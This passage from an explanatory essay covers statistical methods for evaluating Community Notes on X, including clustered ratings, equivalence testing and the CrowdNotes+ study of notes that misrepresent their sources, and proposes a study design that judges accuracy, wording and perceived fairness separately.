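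The number of notes matters too, because ratings of the same note resemble each other, with a correlation of about 0.25 in Li and Bakker's data. If 1,560 ratings cover only 40 notes, with 39 ratings each, the same correction makes them equivalent to about 150 independent ratings for judging the prompt. Recruiting thousands more people would make the results for those 40 notes very precise but add little information about the prompt that produced them.

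### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Researchers often want to show that two groups react alike, for example that Democrats and Republicans find a note equally fair. An ordinary significance test can't establish this. It measures how surprising the data would be if the groups did not differ, and data from a small study will rarely be surprising even when the groups do differ.

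Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe the 6.0% failure rate on the survey platform Prolific as comparable to the 2.4% among people tested in person, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the samples were only 200 and 211 people, so the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from roughly zero to 7.5 percentage points. The true rates could be almost identical, or Prolific's could be several times as high.

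An equivalence test checks whether any difference is too small to matter, rather than whether a difference exists. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin for what counts as too small, such as five percentage points in either direction. The researcher then calculates the range of differences that fit the data, usually a 90% confidence interval, and claims equivalence only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

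Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| People per party | Republicans who call the notes biased | Democrats who do | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 32% | −2 to 14 points | No | Not shown |
| 2,500 | 35% | 33% | 0 to 4 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 35% | 33% | 1 to 3 points | Yes | Yes |

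A careless researcher could conclude from the first study that the parties did not differ, even though it can't rule out a gap of 14 points. The third study finds a real difference but shows that it is small. If half of each party would call the notes biased, a study needs about 1,710 independent ratings from each party to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than five points. If the true gap is two points, it needs about 3,400.

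Researchers must set the margin before they see the result, because afterwards they can always find one that fits. In Li and Bakker's field test, left-leaning raters found the AI notes helpful 6.5 percentage points more often than right-leaning raters did. That gap would fail a five-point margin, but a researcher who chose the margin afterwards might set it at ten points, and the notes would pass.

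The same issue arises when Laprevotte calls the extra notes (85.8%) "on par" with those that only X published (86.5%) because the difference is within noise. The 85.8% figure has an error range of about 0.65 points either way. If the other figure is equally precise, the 90% interval for the difference runs from the extra notes being about 1.5 points worse to 0.1 points better. The two sets would count as equivalent with a margin of two points but not with a margin of one, and Laprevotte did not specify a margin.

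Democrats and Republicans can also report the same average rate of bias while disagreeing about individual notes. This would happen if Democrats saw bias in one half of the notes and Republicans saw it in the other half. A study should therefore also report how far apart the parties are on each note.

### Fluent notes with weak evidence

A large, representative panel could measure perceptions precisely and still approve notes that are wrong. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, looked for this problem in Community Notes about health. Their system, CrowdNotes+, checks whether a note's sources are relevant to the post, then whether the note represents them correctly, and then whether it helps readers. A note that fails one check does not reach the next.

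Of 634 notes that X's raters had found helpful, 68 failed these checks because their sources were irrelevant, and another 89 failed because they misrepresented their sources. The remaining 477, or 75%, passed both checks, and 464 of those also passed the third. One note disputed a claim about heart damage from COVID-19 vaccines but linked to a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines.

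Two human experts examined the 89 notes that misrepresented their sources. Some notes made claims the sources didn't support, some distorted the sources, and others overgeneralised. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent style over factual accuracy.

The evidence for the errors is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the style of the notes, so raters may have approved the faulty ones because they agreed with them, already knew the conclusion was true, or didn't open the links. The first two checks also relied on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The experts reviewed only notes that GPT-4.1 had marked as wrong, so their review would not have shown whether it sometimes passed bad notes or failed good ones elsewhere.

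The checks also measure something narrower than whether a note is true. The note about vaccines and heart disease, for example, may have been correct even though its link was useless. This helps explain why the 75% figure is much lower than the 97% of vaccine notes that medical researchers judged entirely accurate in the 2024 study.

When OpenAI's o3 found its own sources for the posts with approved human notes, 92% of its notes passed all three steps, compared with 73% of the human notes. But GPT-4.1 may favour notes by another OpenAI model, and the third step used a model trained on past verdicts from X's raters.

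### What approval misses

Accuracy and perceived fairness can combine in four ways. The notes in this table all respond to the false claim that unemployment has doubled under Governor Hale:

| | Both parties see it as fair | At least one party sees it as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "Unemployment has not doubled. It went from 4.1% to 4.6%." | The same note, after the commentator's followers decide that the state's figures are rigged |
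| **Inaccurate** | "Unemployment has not doubled. It fell from 4.1% to 3.6%." | "Another lie from Hale's enemies. Unemployment fell to 3.6%." |

A panel that reports only approval can show which notes raters approve of, but not which notes are accurate. It counts a calm, false note that raters approve of as a success and an accurate but unpopular note as a failure. Both mistakes become more likely when an operator also uses approval to train or select the notes, as X does.

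The health notes suggest that neither mistake is rare. Of the 634 approved notes, 157 failed one of the first two checks, while 281 of 634 rejected notes passed both. Raters may have rejected some notes because they were unnecessary or unclear rather than unfair. Even so, if the checks are roughly right, approval was a poor guide to whether a note used its evidence correctly.

### Measuring accuracy, wording and perception separately

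A better study would use separate judges for each property. For example, an operator could use a model to draft notes on 300 political posts, half from each party and some of them in matched pairs. The model would draft notes on every post with each of two prompts, everything else would stay the same, and the judges would see every draft.

| Property | Who judges it | What they see | What they report |
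|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Professional fact-checkers | The post, the note and all the evidence | Whether the sources are relevant, support each statement and leave out nothing important, and whether the note answers the post's claim |
| Wording | Readers trained to spot loaded language | The note, with names and parties replaced by neutral labels | Any insults, loaded terms or comments on motives |
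| Perception | Democrats and Republicans from the general public | The post and the note, as on X | Which party the note favours, if any, and whether it is helpful |

None of the judges would know which prompt produced a note or what the other groups decided. Replacing the names makes it harder for the second group to defend its own party, and asking that group to assume the facts are correct keeps accuracy out of its judgment.

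For the third group, the operator could recruit people at randomly chosen postal addresses. Westwood recommends this for important research because it gives automated respondents little chance to enter the sample. Each person would see only one prompt's note on any post. If each person rated ten notes from a prompt, the operator would need about 425 people from each party, or about 4,200 ratings per party, to test for equivalence within five points. The same people could rate ten notes from the other prompt on different posts.

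The panel would also rate a few planted notes whose accuracy the fact-checkers had already established. Each would come in four versions: accurate and fluent, accurate and clumsy, inaccurate and fluent, and inaccurate and clumsy. If raters lower their ratings less for errors when the writing is fluent, that would directly support Wu and colleagues' explanation. It would also show how reliably the panel's approval indicates accuracy.

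Before seeing any results, the operator would write down what counts as an improvement. One reasonable rule is that a new prompt may reduce the notes' accuracy by no more than a small margin, must not increase loaded language, and must keep the gap between the parties within five points. The note calling unemployment "a complex issue" would then fail on accuracy, however much both parties liked it. If Republicans disliked the plain note with the correct figures, it would still pass on accuracy and wording, and the operator would know that the remaining problem was perception.
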